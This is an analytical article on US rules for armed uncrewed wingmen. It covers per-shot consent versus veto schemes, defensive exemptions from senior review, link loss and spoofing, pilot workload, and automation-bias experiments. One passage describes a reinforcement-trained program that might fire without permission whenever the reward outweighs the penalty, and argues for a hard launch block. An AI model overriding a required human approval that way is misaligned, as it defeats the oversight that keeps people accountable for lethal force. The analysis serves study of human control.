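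She could try to replace her description with a specific group of targets. If a satellite showed four fighters parked at the airfield at 9 p.m., she could order attacks on those four. This looks more like selection, because she has identified discrete aircraft. But a wingman that met a jet at 3:30 a.m. would have to determine whether it was one of the four or a fifth that had landed at midnight. Unless something had tracked the four continuously, the wingman would again be matching a description.

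| Scheme | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to one named aircraft | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Consent to a particular flight | Pilot, as a group | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Veto over a shot at a target the pilot picked | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Veto over a target software picked | Software | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the pilot can still step in when systems fail | Required unless a defensive exemption applies |
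| Zone and target class | Software | Autonomous, and operator-supervised on the same condition | Required unless a defensive exemption applies |

United States policy classifies a wingman that can switch between schemes according to the one with the stricter requirements. The whole system needs senior review if any non-exempt mode lets software choose targets, no matter how rarely operators use that mode.

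### A selected formation that scatters

A specific group of targets is hardest to distinguish from a description of targets when the group breaks up. An essay in Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to the essay, letting the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. The essay calls on the Pentagon to clarify the definition.

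The same thing can happen faster in the air. For example, a pilot might mark four enemy fighters flying together and authorize a wingman to attack them. The fighters could then split up and turn in different directions before the wingman fires.

The more natural reading of the directive is that the pilot selected four individual aircraft, which remain the selected targets wherever they go. The directive could also be read to mean that the pilot selected a formation, so the selection lapsed when the formation broke up. But fighters under attack nearly always separate, and a permission that lapsed whenever they did would be of little use.

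This second reading works only while the wingman can distinguish the original four fighters from other aircraft. If its sensors follow all four through the turn, each track can still be traced to something the pilot marked. If it loses the tracks for a minute, at 300 metres per second each fighter could be anywhere within 18 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres. If the wingman then detects a fighter of the same type in that area, it can't confirm that the fighter is one of the four. Attacking it without new authorization would mean selecting a new target, which a semi-autonomous weapon may not do. In the tank case, the 20-minute gap makes this the more likely outcome, unless another sensor watched the tanks the whole time.

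Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its users intended must stop or get further input from an operator. For a wingman, getting that input would mean sending the pilot a new request that shows which tracks the aircraft kept and which it lost. The request takes seconds and needs a working link. A designer who wanted to avoid the delay and the need for a link would be tempted to let the software decide that two tracks are "probably" the same aircraft, and the directive sets no standard for how sure the software must be.

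The missile's category does not change if the fighters scatter after launch. If its seeker locks onto a fifth aircraft, the directive would class the result as an unintended engagement, meaning force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. But because pilots know that fighters scatter, procedures that ignored this could hardly be said to maximize the probability that only the selected aircraft are in the basket.

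### Senior review

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first, and the head of acquisition for the second.

At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, testers must have shown how the weapon performs against an enemy trying to defeat it, and must have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

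Fielding means operational use, so the missile tests of July and November 2026 did not count. If the Air Force uses CCAs only as it describes, with a human deciding on every weapons release against a chosen target, it does not need a senior review.

A software update could change that. The directive requires a review when a modification makes a weapon autonomous, and a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially. The Air Force has designed the CCA to accept mission software from several companies, so an approval based on one company's way of selecting targets might not cover another's, even in the same aircraft. The directive does not define "substantially", so someone in the Pentagon would have to judge each replacement.

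The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. According to Basumallik and colleagues, Congress now requires written notice within 30 days of a waiver, with an unclassified description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. An earlier law requires yearly reports on approvals and deployments through 2029.

The public knows little about how the process works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not say whether any had by then. If few or no weapons go through the review, the services may be cautious, or the exemptions may cover most of what they want to build.

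### How far the defensive exemptions could stretch

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons used for defense and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

One exemption covers the defense of bases with people in them and of crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft. The weapon may select and attack materiel targets, but only for local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave too little time or involve too many threats for people to handle one by one. The exemption includes defense over a network, so the weapon need not be aboard what it defends.

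A wingman could use this exemption to shoot down an enemy missile 30 seconds away from a tanker, because the target is equipment, the attack is time-critical and the tanker has people aboard. The tanker's escort would have to be able to stop the wingman, but would not have to approve the shot.

Patrols far from the base they protect are harder to classify. Suppose a wingman meets a cruise missile 300 kilometres from an air base. At an illustrative 250 metres per second, the missile would take 20 minutes to reach the base. A person would have ample time to decide whether to fire, so the attack is hardly time-critical yet, and it is doubtful that 300 kilometres counts as "local". If 60 missiles came at once, the case for calling it a saturation attack would be much stronger.

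Another exemption covers the defense of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels that are deployed on operations. It also requires operator supervision and restricts targets to materiel. But it omits the limits to local defense and to time-critical or saturation attacks, and the directive's flow chart shows the same difference. Read literally, the policy places fewer limits on a supervised weapon when it protects an uncrewed vehicle or vessel than when it protects a crew.

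This exemption could matter greatly for wingmen, because each is an autonomous vehicle. Almost any enemy aircraft within missile range endangers a wingman sent ahead of its leader. If destroying such an aircraft counts as defending the wingman, the exemption could cover much of air combat, including shots at fighters that have not yet fired.

The first of two limits is the directive's word "defending". A wingman that flies into enemy airspace to hunt fighters creates the danger to itself, so officials could fairly call the mission an attack. But the directive does not require the enemy to shoot first, and an escort mission is defensive even though the wingman is likely to fire early.

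The second is the word "materiel", for which the directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. Missiles and uncrewed aircraft plainly qualify. A crewed fighter is also equipment, and existing air defenses with automatic modes fire at crewed aircraft as well as missiles, which supports a broad reading. But if a vehicle counts as materiel even with people inside, the word excludes little except soldiers on foot. The limit would make more sense if it were meant to require senior review when a weapon that chooses its own targets is likely to kill someone. On this narrower reading, a wingman could defend itself against missiles and drones without senior review, but not against a crewed fighter.

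No one outside a military service automatically checks which reading that service adopts. The services submit the weapons they think need review, and Pentagon guidance must require them to document any decision that an exemption applies. A working group of officials can advise them only if they ask. An updated directive could close much of this gap by adding "local" and "time-critical" to the exemption for uncrewed vehicles and stating whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel.

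### What Congress may add

Congress could also write such rules into law. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would make the existing review process law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment", still without defining them closely. More concretely, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its operation. The weapon would need a fail-safe way to return to manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses.

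These requirements would not ban a zone with a target class, but they would make such a scheme hard to use without a link, because an operator who cannot reach the wingman cannot supervise or stop it. Per-shot consent would easily meet the supervision requirement. The records could be most useful in the scattered-formation case, where investigators would want to know whether the software had followed a marked aircraft or picked a similar-looking one.

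Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about another update to the directive because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law that humans have a central role in decisions about force. A statute would bind later defense secretaries, who can rewrite the directive themselves.

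The House committee's version, approved on June 5, would leave more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update its directive after considering many of the same issues. As of July, neither version was law, and Liang judged it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

The Senate draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon has begun to set up its own, the Autonomous Warfare Command. A November 30 memo directed officials to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year. If Congress passed no legislation, the defense secretary could delegate the powers he already has, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

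## Per-shot consent by a pilot

Under per-shot consent, the wingman fires only if a human has approved that particular shot. This scheme is closest to how fighter pilots already work, since they decide on every missile their jet fires. But one pilot may now also have to decide on missiles aboard several other aircraft while flying and defending his or her own.

### From nomination to launch

Suppose an F-22 pilot leads several wingmen, and one of them detects an unknown aircraft. (The times and distances in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.) The wingman's software first nominates the aircraft as a target. To do so, it needs a steady track, some evidence of what the object is, and a calculation that a missile could reach it. Designers have to set these thresholds carefully because every nomination takes some of the pilot's attention.

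The wingman then shows the pilot its evidence. A useful message gives the target's position, the grounds for thinking it hostile and anything that counts against the shot, such as a friendly aircraft 3 kilometres away. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires displays to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. A request should therefore also state what the wingman will do if the pilot agrees, for example launch one missile at about 60 kilometres within the next 20 seconds.

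The pilot can approve the shot, refuse it or not respond. Refusal and silence both stop the shot, but the software should handle them differently. After a refusal, it should not repeat the request unless something has changed, because repeated prompts could wear the pilot down. After silence, it can repeat the request or send it to someone else.

An approval has to lapse after a set time, because the facts behind it change. If the pilot approves at 70 kilometres and the wingman plans to launch at 60, the approval must last about 17 seconds. A ten-second limit would force the pilot to answer a second request about the same aircraft. If the limit were two minutes, the target could fly 36 kilometres before the wingman fired, and the pilot's knowledge of what else was nearby would be out of date. The approval should also end early if the wingman loses the track, the identification changes or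 another aircraft comes too close to the target. The software checks these conditions once more before launching.

Australia has provided the best-documented live example. On December 8, 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed wingman designed by Boeing's Australian division, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile. According to Boeing (2025), an F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target and shared the data with the MQ-28 and an E-7A radar aircraft, whose operator had custody of the MQ-28. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorization from the E-7A rather than from the fighter pilot flying alongside, and fired. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*, the head of the Australian air force said the operator gave the MQ-28 authority to "deploy, engage, and fire". FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM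 shot with minimal human input* reported that humans gave four commands in total. Neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the MQ-28 could have identified the target by itself, so the test is better evidence for the last steps of the sequence than for the first ones.

In the July 2026 CCA test, Anduril's software received a target track, an operator ordered the YFQ-44A to engage it, and the aircraft fired, according to a company statement quoted in Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026). An order that the operator initiates is also per-shot consent if it specifies the target and covers a single release. In early 2026, an F-22 pilot rehearsed the pilot's role by directing an MQ-20 through simulated attacks on threats, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

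Major Trent McMullen told a 2026 aviation conference that his test teams require software agents, programs that choose their own actions, to request permission before any simulated shot, Aerospace America reported. His squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida flies two XQ-58s, uncrewed jets that stand in for CCAs, and has tested the agents in simulated long-range fights. The requirement covers both agents that follow fixed scripts and those trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score.

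Requiring a pilot's consent for each shot matters most when the aircraft's program learned its behaviour through training. Engineers know what a scripted program will do because they wrote it, but a program trained to win air battles will do whatever won them in training. If training merely deducted points for firing without permission, the program might still fire whenever the expected gain outweighed the penalty. A separate check that blocks the launch command until the pilot approves works regardless of what the program has learned.

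### What exactly the pilot approves

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who helps manage uncrewed aircraft for the Air Force's Air Combat Command, told the same conference that software can identify threats and recommend engagements, but that operators still validate that a target is hostile and authorize weapons release. A pilot can make those two decisions at different times. The pilot could confirm that a track is hostile early on, when there is time to look at the evidence, and approve the launch later in a second, quicker step.

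An approval to launch can also cover more or less.

| The pilot approves | The wingman may then | It must ask again |
|---|---|---|
| A track | Follow the target and prepare an attack | Before any launch |
| One missile | Launch once at that track | Before a second missile |
| Several missiles | Launch up to a stated number at that track | When it has used that number |
| An engagement to completion | Keep attacking that track until the software judges it destroyed | Before attacking a different target |

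Pilots often have good reason to approve two missiles together. If each has a 60 percent chance of hitting, and the chances are independent, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one hits. Approving both together is still per-shot consent, because the pilot knows how many missiles will be fired and at what.

A pilot who approves an engagement to completion leaves the software to determine whether the target is destroyed, which is hard at long range. The wingman might fire a third and a fourth missile at an enemy who had given up and turned for home, several minutes after the approval and perhaps towards airspace that the pilot had never checked. The pilot has named the target but not approved each release, so this is not strictly per-shot consent, although US policy would still class the wingman as semi-autonomous.

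### How consent differs from a veto

Per-shot consent and a veto scheme can use the same display, evidence and countdown. The difference is that if the pilot does not answer before the countdown ends, the wingman holds fire under consent but fires under a veto.

Suppose eight messages reach a pilot at once, each with a 20-second limit, and the pilot needs ten seconds to deal with each. The pilot gets through two before the rest expire. If each shot requires consent, the wingmen hold fire on the other six targets until the software sends new requests, whereas under a veto scheme they fire at all six without any human having considered them.

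Jamming has a similar effect, since it prevents shots under a consent scheme but lets them proceed under a veto scheme by blocking the pilot's objection. Designers can reduce this danger by starting the countdown only after the pilot's aircraft confirms that it has received the message. But the aircraft's computer can confirm receipt even if the pilot hasn't read the message.

A veto makes the most sense when wrongly holding fire is more dangerous than wrongly firing. If a missile is seconds away from a tanker, waiting for a busy pilot to consent could kill the tanker's crew. The choice is rarely as clear with a fighter 70 kilometres away, because the team can usually turn away to gain time.

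Some schemes described as vetoes actually rely on consent, because the pilot approves the attack first and then has a countdown in which to cancel it.

### What the Air Force has promised

When the Air Force began flying CCAs with inert missiles in early 2026, it said in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* that a human keeps authority over weapons release decisions during development and testing. This wording could also describe a pilot who can only object to a shot, since that pilot still has some authority over it.

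The U.S. Air Force was firmer after the July test. It said that a human makes every decision to release a weapon, that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons", and that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. The same press release quoted General White's remark that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

The two statements are compatible if the first is about the decision to fire and the second about carrying it out. Approval of one missile against one track fits both, as does approval of a fixed number of missiles. The pilot sets the parameters (the target, the number of missiles and the time limit), and the software flies the aircraft to the launch point, passes data to the missile and releases it. Approval of an engagement to completion fits White's remark, but it fits the promise only if one human decision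 can cover releases that the pilot did not individually foresee.

A veto over a target that software picked does not fit the promise on any ordinary reading, because a pilot who says nothing may not have decided anything. It is less clear whether permission to attack a class of target within a zone fits. "Parameters" could mean a block of airspace and a type of aircraft, and the Air Force could argue that the pilot decided on the release by setting them. But US policy would then class the wingman as an autonomous weapon, which would seem inconsistent with a promise not to employ weapons autonomously.

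The July test matched the narrow reading, since one operator gave the order to engage one simulated target. Borger's account also describes approval of individual weapon releases. He traced this practice to Directive 3000.09, which does not require it. The Air Force seems to intend per-shot consent or something close to it, but it chose wording that would also allow broader authorization.

The "at all times" part of the promise is the hardest to keep, because no air force can guarantee a radio link that an enemy is trying to jam.

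### A budget of 67 seconds

In the engagement worked through earlier, with the aircraft closing at 600 metres per second, the team has about 67 seconds between detection at 100 kilometres and launch at 60 kilometres. Suppose the software needs 12 seconds to form a steady track, 25 to identify the target, 3 to send the request and 5 to prepare the launch. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to reply, the total is 55 seconds, which leaves 12 to spare.

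If eight wingmen each face a different target at the same distance, the pilot cannot answer all eight requests in time. At ten seconds each, they take 80 seconds, which is more than the whole budget even if the software worked instantly. With the software's times included, the first request reaches the pilot 40 seconds after detection, and the pilot can answer only two requests in time for a launch at 60 kilometres. The fourth missile launches at 49 kilometres and the eighth at 25, nearly a minute late, so an enemy with a similar missile could have fired first.

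Past proposals have ranged from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. It is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. A team of fewer than eight can also produce a long queue if each wingman finds several targets.

To find how many requests the pilot can answer in time, subtract the launch distance from the detection distance and divide by the closing speed. Then take away the software's 45 seconds and divide what remains by the length of a reply. Changing one figure at a time gives very different answers:

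| Change from the example | Seconds from detection to planned launch | Requests answered in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 2 |
| Detection at 150 km | 150 | 10 |
| Detection at 80 km | 33 | 0 |
| Closing speed of 900 m/s | 44 | 0 |
| Closing speed of 300 m/s | 133 | 8 |
| Launch at 40 km | 100 | 5 |
| Replies in 5 seconds | 67 | 4 |

Detecting the enemy earlier, for example with another aircraft's sensors, gains the most time. The team can also close more slowly by having wingmen fly across the enemy's path instead of straight at it, though a missile launched sideways loses some of its range. If a stealthy target is first detected at 80 kilometres, the software's work takes longer than the 33 seconds available, so even a wingman that did not need the pilot's consent would launch late.

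There are no reliable public figures for the range of a CCA's sensors, so nobody outside the program can turn this example into a forecast. A single range figure for the AIM-120 would not help much either, because the missile reaches farthest when a fast, high-flying aircraft launches it at an oncoming target, and much less far if the target turns and flies away.

Software can also shorten the queue by combining four fighters flying together into one request, or by removing duplicates when two wingmen nominate the same aircraft. It can put the most urgent request first, but the order then determines which targets a busy pilot never gets to.

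Quicker replies would also help. In the example, halving the reply time doubles the number of requests the pilot can answer. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in Air Force acquisition, warned in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data". He wants choosing what to shoot to be largely intuitive for the person in the fight. However, a designer can easily shorten replies by hiding evidence the pilot needs to judge the shot.

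### When the pilot is busy

Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that a pilot flying at top speed to intercept an enemy may be able to give a wingman only one input every five minutes. His five-minute figure is illustrative. In that time, two aircraft closing at 600 metres per second would cover 180 kilometres, so an entire engagement could begin and end between two inputs. In the 67-second example, the pilot has about 22 seconds to reply in time. If the pilot had one free moment every five minutes, at a time unrelated to the fight, the chance of it falling within those 22 seconds would be about 7 percent. A request can prompt the pilot to make time, but that takes attention away from something else.

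*Search* adds that one person could manage perhaps hundreds of aircraft on patrols in fixed areas, but only one if it had to be landed with a joystick. The limit depends on how often each aircraft needs a human. Under per-shot consent, wingmen need very little attention on patrol but a great deal in a fight, when several may ask to fire within the same minute. *Search* proposes that manuals rate a task as harder for the software when the software needs commands more often than the operator can give them. On patrol, software that is short of commands can choose its own route, but under per-shot consent it may not fire without approval, so it fires less when the pilot can't answer every request.

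A pilot who is dodging a missile should not receive firing requests, because he or she will probably either not respond or tap "approve" without checking. If the dodge takes 40 seconds, the enemy comes 24 kilometres closer. The team can accept that lost distance or let someone else answer the requests.

An operator in a larger aircraft is the obvious substitute for the pilot. In an Australian trial reported by Janes, one operator aboard an E-7A controlled two MQ-28s in flight and a third that was digital. This operator does not have to fly the aircraft, and having a second person answer requests cuts the time to answer eight from 80 seconds to 40. But the E-7A normally stays farther from the fight, so its link to the wingman is longer and easier to jam. The team also needs to agree in advance who takes over and when, because if two people hold authority over the same wingman, one may approve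 a shot that the other has just refused.

The wingman could instead switch to a veto scheme whenever its pilot is busy. It could then fire without a reply when the pilot is least able to object, and the Air Force could hardly keep saying that a human makes every release decision.

### When the link fails

If the link fails before the pilot has answered, the wingman should hold fire. It can keep tracking the target, look for another aircraft to relay its messages and follow a planned route home. Search notes that traditional aircraft follow a fixed set of pre-approved actions when they lose contact, so people know in advance what they will do. Newer software may not follow a script, and he would like operators to judge its unexpected actions on their merits. They cannot do that while the link is down, which is a good reason to keep the wingman's use of weapons scripted.

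A communications failure between approval and launch is harder to handle. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft must not select and engage new targets if it lost communications. The weapon could still attack a target that an operator had already selected. The matching paragraph of the 2023 directive omits this prohibition, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect.

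If the link drops after the pilot approves a shot, the pilot can no longer withdraw the approval before the wingman fires. But if the wingman always holds fire when the link is lost, an enemy can cancel an approved shot by jamming. A short time limit is a reasonable compromise. With a 20-second limit, the wingman could act on an approval for at most 20 seconds after losing the link, and only if it had tracked the target continuously. Pilots need to know this rule before they fly, because it changes what they agree to when they approve a shot.

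If the link fails after launch, the wingman should keep guiding the missile, because an abandoned missile is more likely to hit the wrong aircraft.

Under these defaults, a wingman without a link is not allowed to shoot even at a fighter that is attacking it. It can still turn away or jam the fighter's radar. Because no crew would die if the enemy destroyed it, an air force can accept this rule more easily for a wingman than for a crewed jet.

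An enemy might also try to send a false approval. Speakers at the aviation conference named spoofed communications as a risk. Spoofing is worse than jamming because it could produce a shot that no pilot wanted. Engineers can guard against it by giving each approval a cryptographic code that is valid for only one request, so that an enemy could neither forge an approval nor record an old one and replay it.

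### The case for consent

Borger presents the scheme as a sensible division of labour. Operators give commands that state their intent, software handles the procedural tasks, and people concentrate on judgment and adaptation in what he calls the "gray space" of warfare. On this view, software should steer the wingman and calculate the missile's path, while the pilot decides whether to destroy the target aircraft. Even Search, who wants the Air Force to give its software more latitude, would leave that decision to people. He expects that software may one day control a CCA from engine start until it returns to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment".

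Per-shot consent also protects against software that is not yet trustworthy. On its first live flight on one of these aircraft, the autonomy software only had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search stepped in and put the aircraft on a planned heading. Nobody could correct a missile launch that way, but with per-shot consent, a wrong recommendation does no harm unless a human also accepts it. Every request and reply can also be recorded. McMullen argues that trust will depend on whether people can question agents after a mission about why they made particular decisions, much as instructors question pilots in a debrief.

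Supporters can reply that the Air Force can shorten the queue by assigning each pilot fewer wingmen. A pilot with two or three wingmen, good sensors and a handful of targets could approve every shot with little delay. But Borger says the Air Force needs CCAs because its adversaries are building more aircraft and weapons. Per-shot consent works worst when many targets arrive together, and smaller teams would require more crewed fighters for the same number of wingmen. Per-shot consent also prevents mistakes only if the pilot notices when a recommendation is wrong, and ten seconds may not be enough for that.

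## How much judgment a pilot's consent contains: the experimental evidence

A pilot who approves a shot within ten seconds may have weighed the evidence and agreed with the wingman's software, or may only have repeated its recommendation. The pilot taps the same button in both cases, so psychologists tell the two apart by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they accept it.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead a pilot to act on wrong advice, for example by approving a shot at an airliner that the software has labelled hostile, or to overlook something the system didn't flag, such as a friendly jet near the target. Cummings (2004), in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, argued that once a computer has offered an answer, people tend to ignore contrary evidence or not look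 for it, and that time pressure makes this worse. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

A log of approvals is weak evidence about either mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that software makes 1,000 requests to fire and 10 are wrong. One pilot approves all 1,000. Another approves every sound request and refuses nine of the ten wrong ones. Their answers match 991 times, but the first pilot would fire on ten wrong targets and the second on one. An experiment therefore has to examine the rare cases in which the software is wrong.

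### Identifying aircraft in seven or ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple version of the pilot's task. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten that counted.

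In most rounds, participants gave an answer, then received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still under way.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on the AI most. In a statistical model, their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. People with a little knowledge may trust AI without knowing its limits. Switching was not always a mistake, though, because the advice was often right.

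People also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. A pilot might likewise rely most on the software when a target is hard to identify, which may also be when the software is most likely to be wrong.

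However, the average participant identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

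| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% of rounds | 9.0% of rounds |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right | 44.4% of rounds | 45.1% of rounds |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

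Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But their totals cover nearly every easier round with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Many of the people in the last row probably had no reason to change their answer. The same problem would make the figures in the third row too low, because wrong advice can't mislead someone who has already given the wrong answer.

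Even so, most people kept their own answer when the AI was wrong, though they had looked at the aircraft for only a few seconds. An approval given in seconds can therefore contain judgment about the target. But the cadets had a clear picture, saw one aircraft at a time, and had nothing else to do.

### Why a cockpit is harder

Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so neither experiment tested what happens when the advice comes first. Under per-shot consent, the wingman's request usually arrives with the target already labelled hostile, and the pilot may have no independent view for the recommendation to contradict.

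The pilot may also be unable to check the advice. The 8.3 percent figure comes from rounds in which participants could see for themselves that the AI was wrong. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their error count because one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not be sure of the right answer by looking. Pilots are often in this position beyond visual range, especially when the display shows only a label.

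In addition, the AI in the experiments was wrong about half the time. A useful wingman would be right far more often, which could make its rare mistakes harder to catch. In a review that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a wingman's software were right 99 percent of the time (an invented figure), a pilot who handled 50 requests in training would have about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it make a mistake, and would then have learned that checking is a waste of time.

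The cadets weren't pilots either. They volunteered from a required course, for a small amount of course credit, and took a survey with no lives at stake. Their better results may come from military training, lessons about AI or greater effort. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause. They surveyed the cadets three years after the civilians, and the cadets started out much better at the task, although the gap in results remained after adjusting for practice scores.

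The experiments also could not measure what people miss when a system gives no recommendation, because participants who got none had no chance to revise their answers. This leaves out a serious danger, in which a wingman correctly identifies the enemy fighter but does not warn the pilot about the friendly aircraft behind it.

Pilots can also repeat the software's errors without being biased, if they follow air force procedures that require them to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues would attribute such errors to senior officers' decisions rather than to the pilot's automation bias.

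### Consent and veto with several drones

Engineers who study how one person can run several drones use the terms management by consent, which corresponds to per-shot consent, and management by exception, which corresponds to a veto scheme.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, compared management by consent and management by exception with manual control. Twelve people operated one, two and four simulated drones in a target-finding task. Some had a decision aid that was always right and others had one that was right 95 percent of the time, but they weren't told which. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. Participants' ratings of workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of drones and the accuracy of the aid as well as the type of control.

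A likely explanation is that manual control left people too busy, while management by exception let their attention drift. An operator who must approve each proposal has to look at it at least briefly. But the experiment had only twelve participants and no more than four drones, so it can't show how many requests people can handle before they start approving them by reflex.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later built a simulation in which one person supervised four highly autonomous drones attacking air defenses on a tight schedule. They tested four levels of automated help. When the workload was low, people worked in much the same way at all four levels. Those who used management by exception showed signs of automation bias. This fits the earlier result and suggests that pilots, even with a working link, would scrutinize a wingman's choices less if it fired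 unless someone objected.

Another laboratory experiment tested how time pressure affects people planning Tomahawk cruise missile strikes. They used the automation significantly more often when short of time, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly. Using automation more does not necessarily mean using less judgment, because a hurried pilot who asks the software for a target's speed still has to decide what that speed means.

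None of these people was flying a fighter, with fuel to watch, a radio to answer and enemy missiles to avoid.

### What flight trials have disclosed about workload

In a US air combat training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base, announced in July 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones, which also stand in for CCAs in the squadron's software tests. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025), the Air Force Research Laboratory's official account, reports that the flight reduced the pilots' workload and improved their awareness of the situation.

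The account includes no measurement to support this and no baseline for the lower workload. Two drones that fly themselves are surely less work than two that a pilot must steer, but they could still be more work than no drones. A useful measurement would compare pilots' response times, mistakes and ratings of difficulty on the same mission with and without the drones.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Fighters Control Semi-Autonomous Drones in ‘Crucial’ Test* noted that the laboratory did not explain how the crews controlled the drones or what manoeuvres the aircraft flew. Hodges does not mention requests to fire, so the event may not have tested consent. Comparing how the two fighters' crews coped could have been informative, because the F-16C has one seat while the F-15E also carries a weapons system officer. If the Air Force made that comparison, it published no results.

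Later trials with the F-22 used one drone at a time, either an MQ-20 or an actual CCA. Both types of CCA also flew beside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but D'Urso reports that the fighters did not control them.

The announced achievement of these flights was that the drone received a pilot's commands and carried them out. This was a necessary first step, but it doesn't show that a pilot can judge several targets at once or would notice a wrong recommendation. With only one drone, the flights also couldn't test how a pilot copes when two wingmen need attention at the same time.

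The Air Force has sounded less confident since its 2025 account. General Cropsey said in December 2026 that the mental load on operators was "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything the service needs, Trevithick reported. He was speaking about operators in general rather than reporting the result of a CCA trial. But he went on to apply the concern to CCAs, which suggests that the 2025 flight did not settle the workload problem.

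### Ways to protect the pilot's judgment

Better training could help, but display design also matters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Neither approach is perfect, and both must be explained clearly and consistently to pilots.

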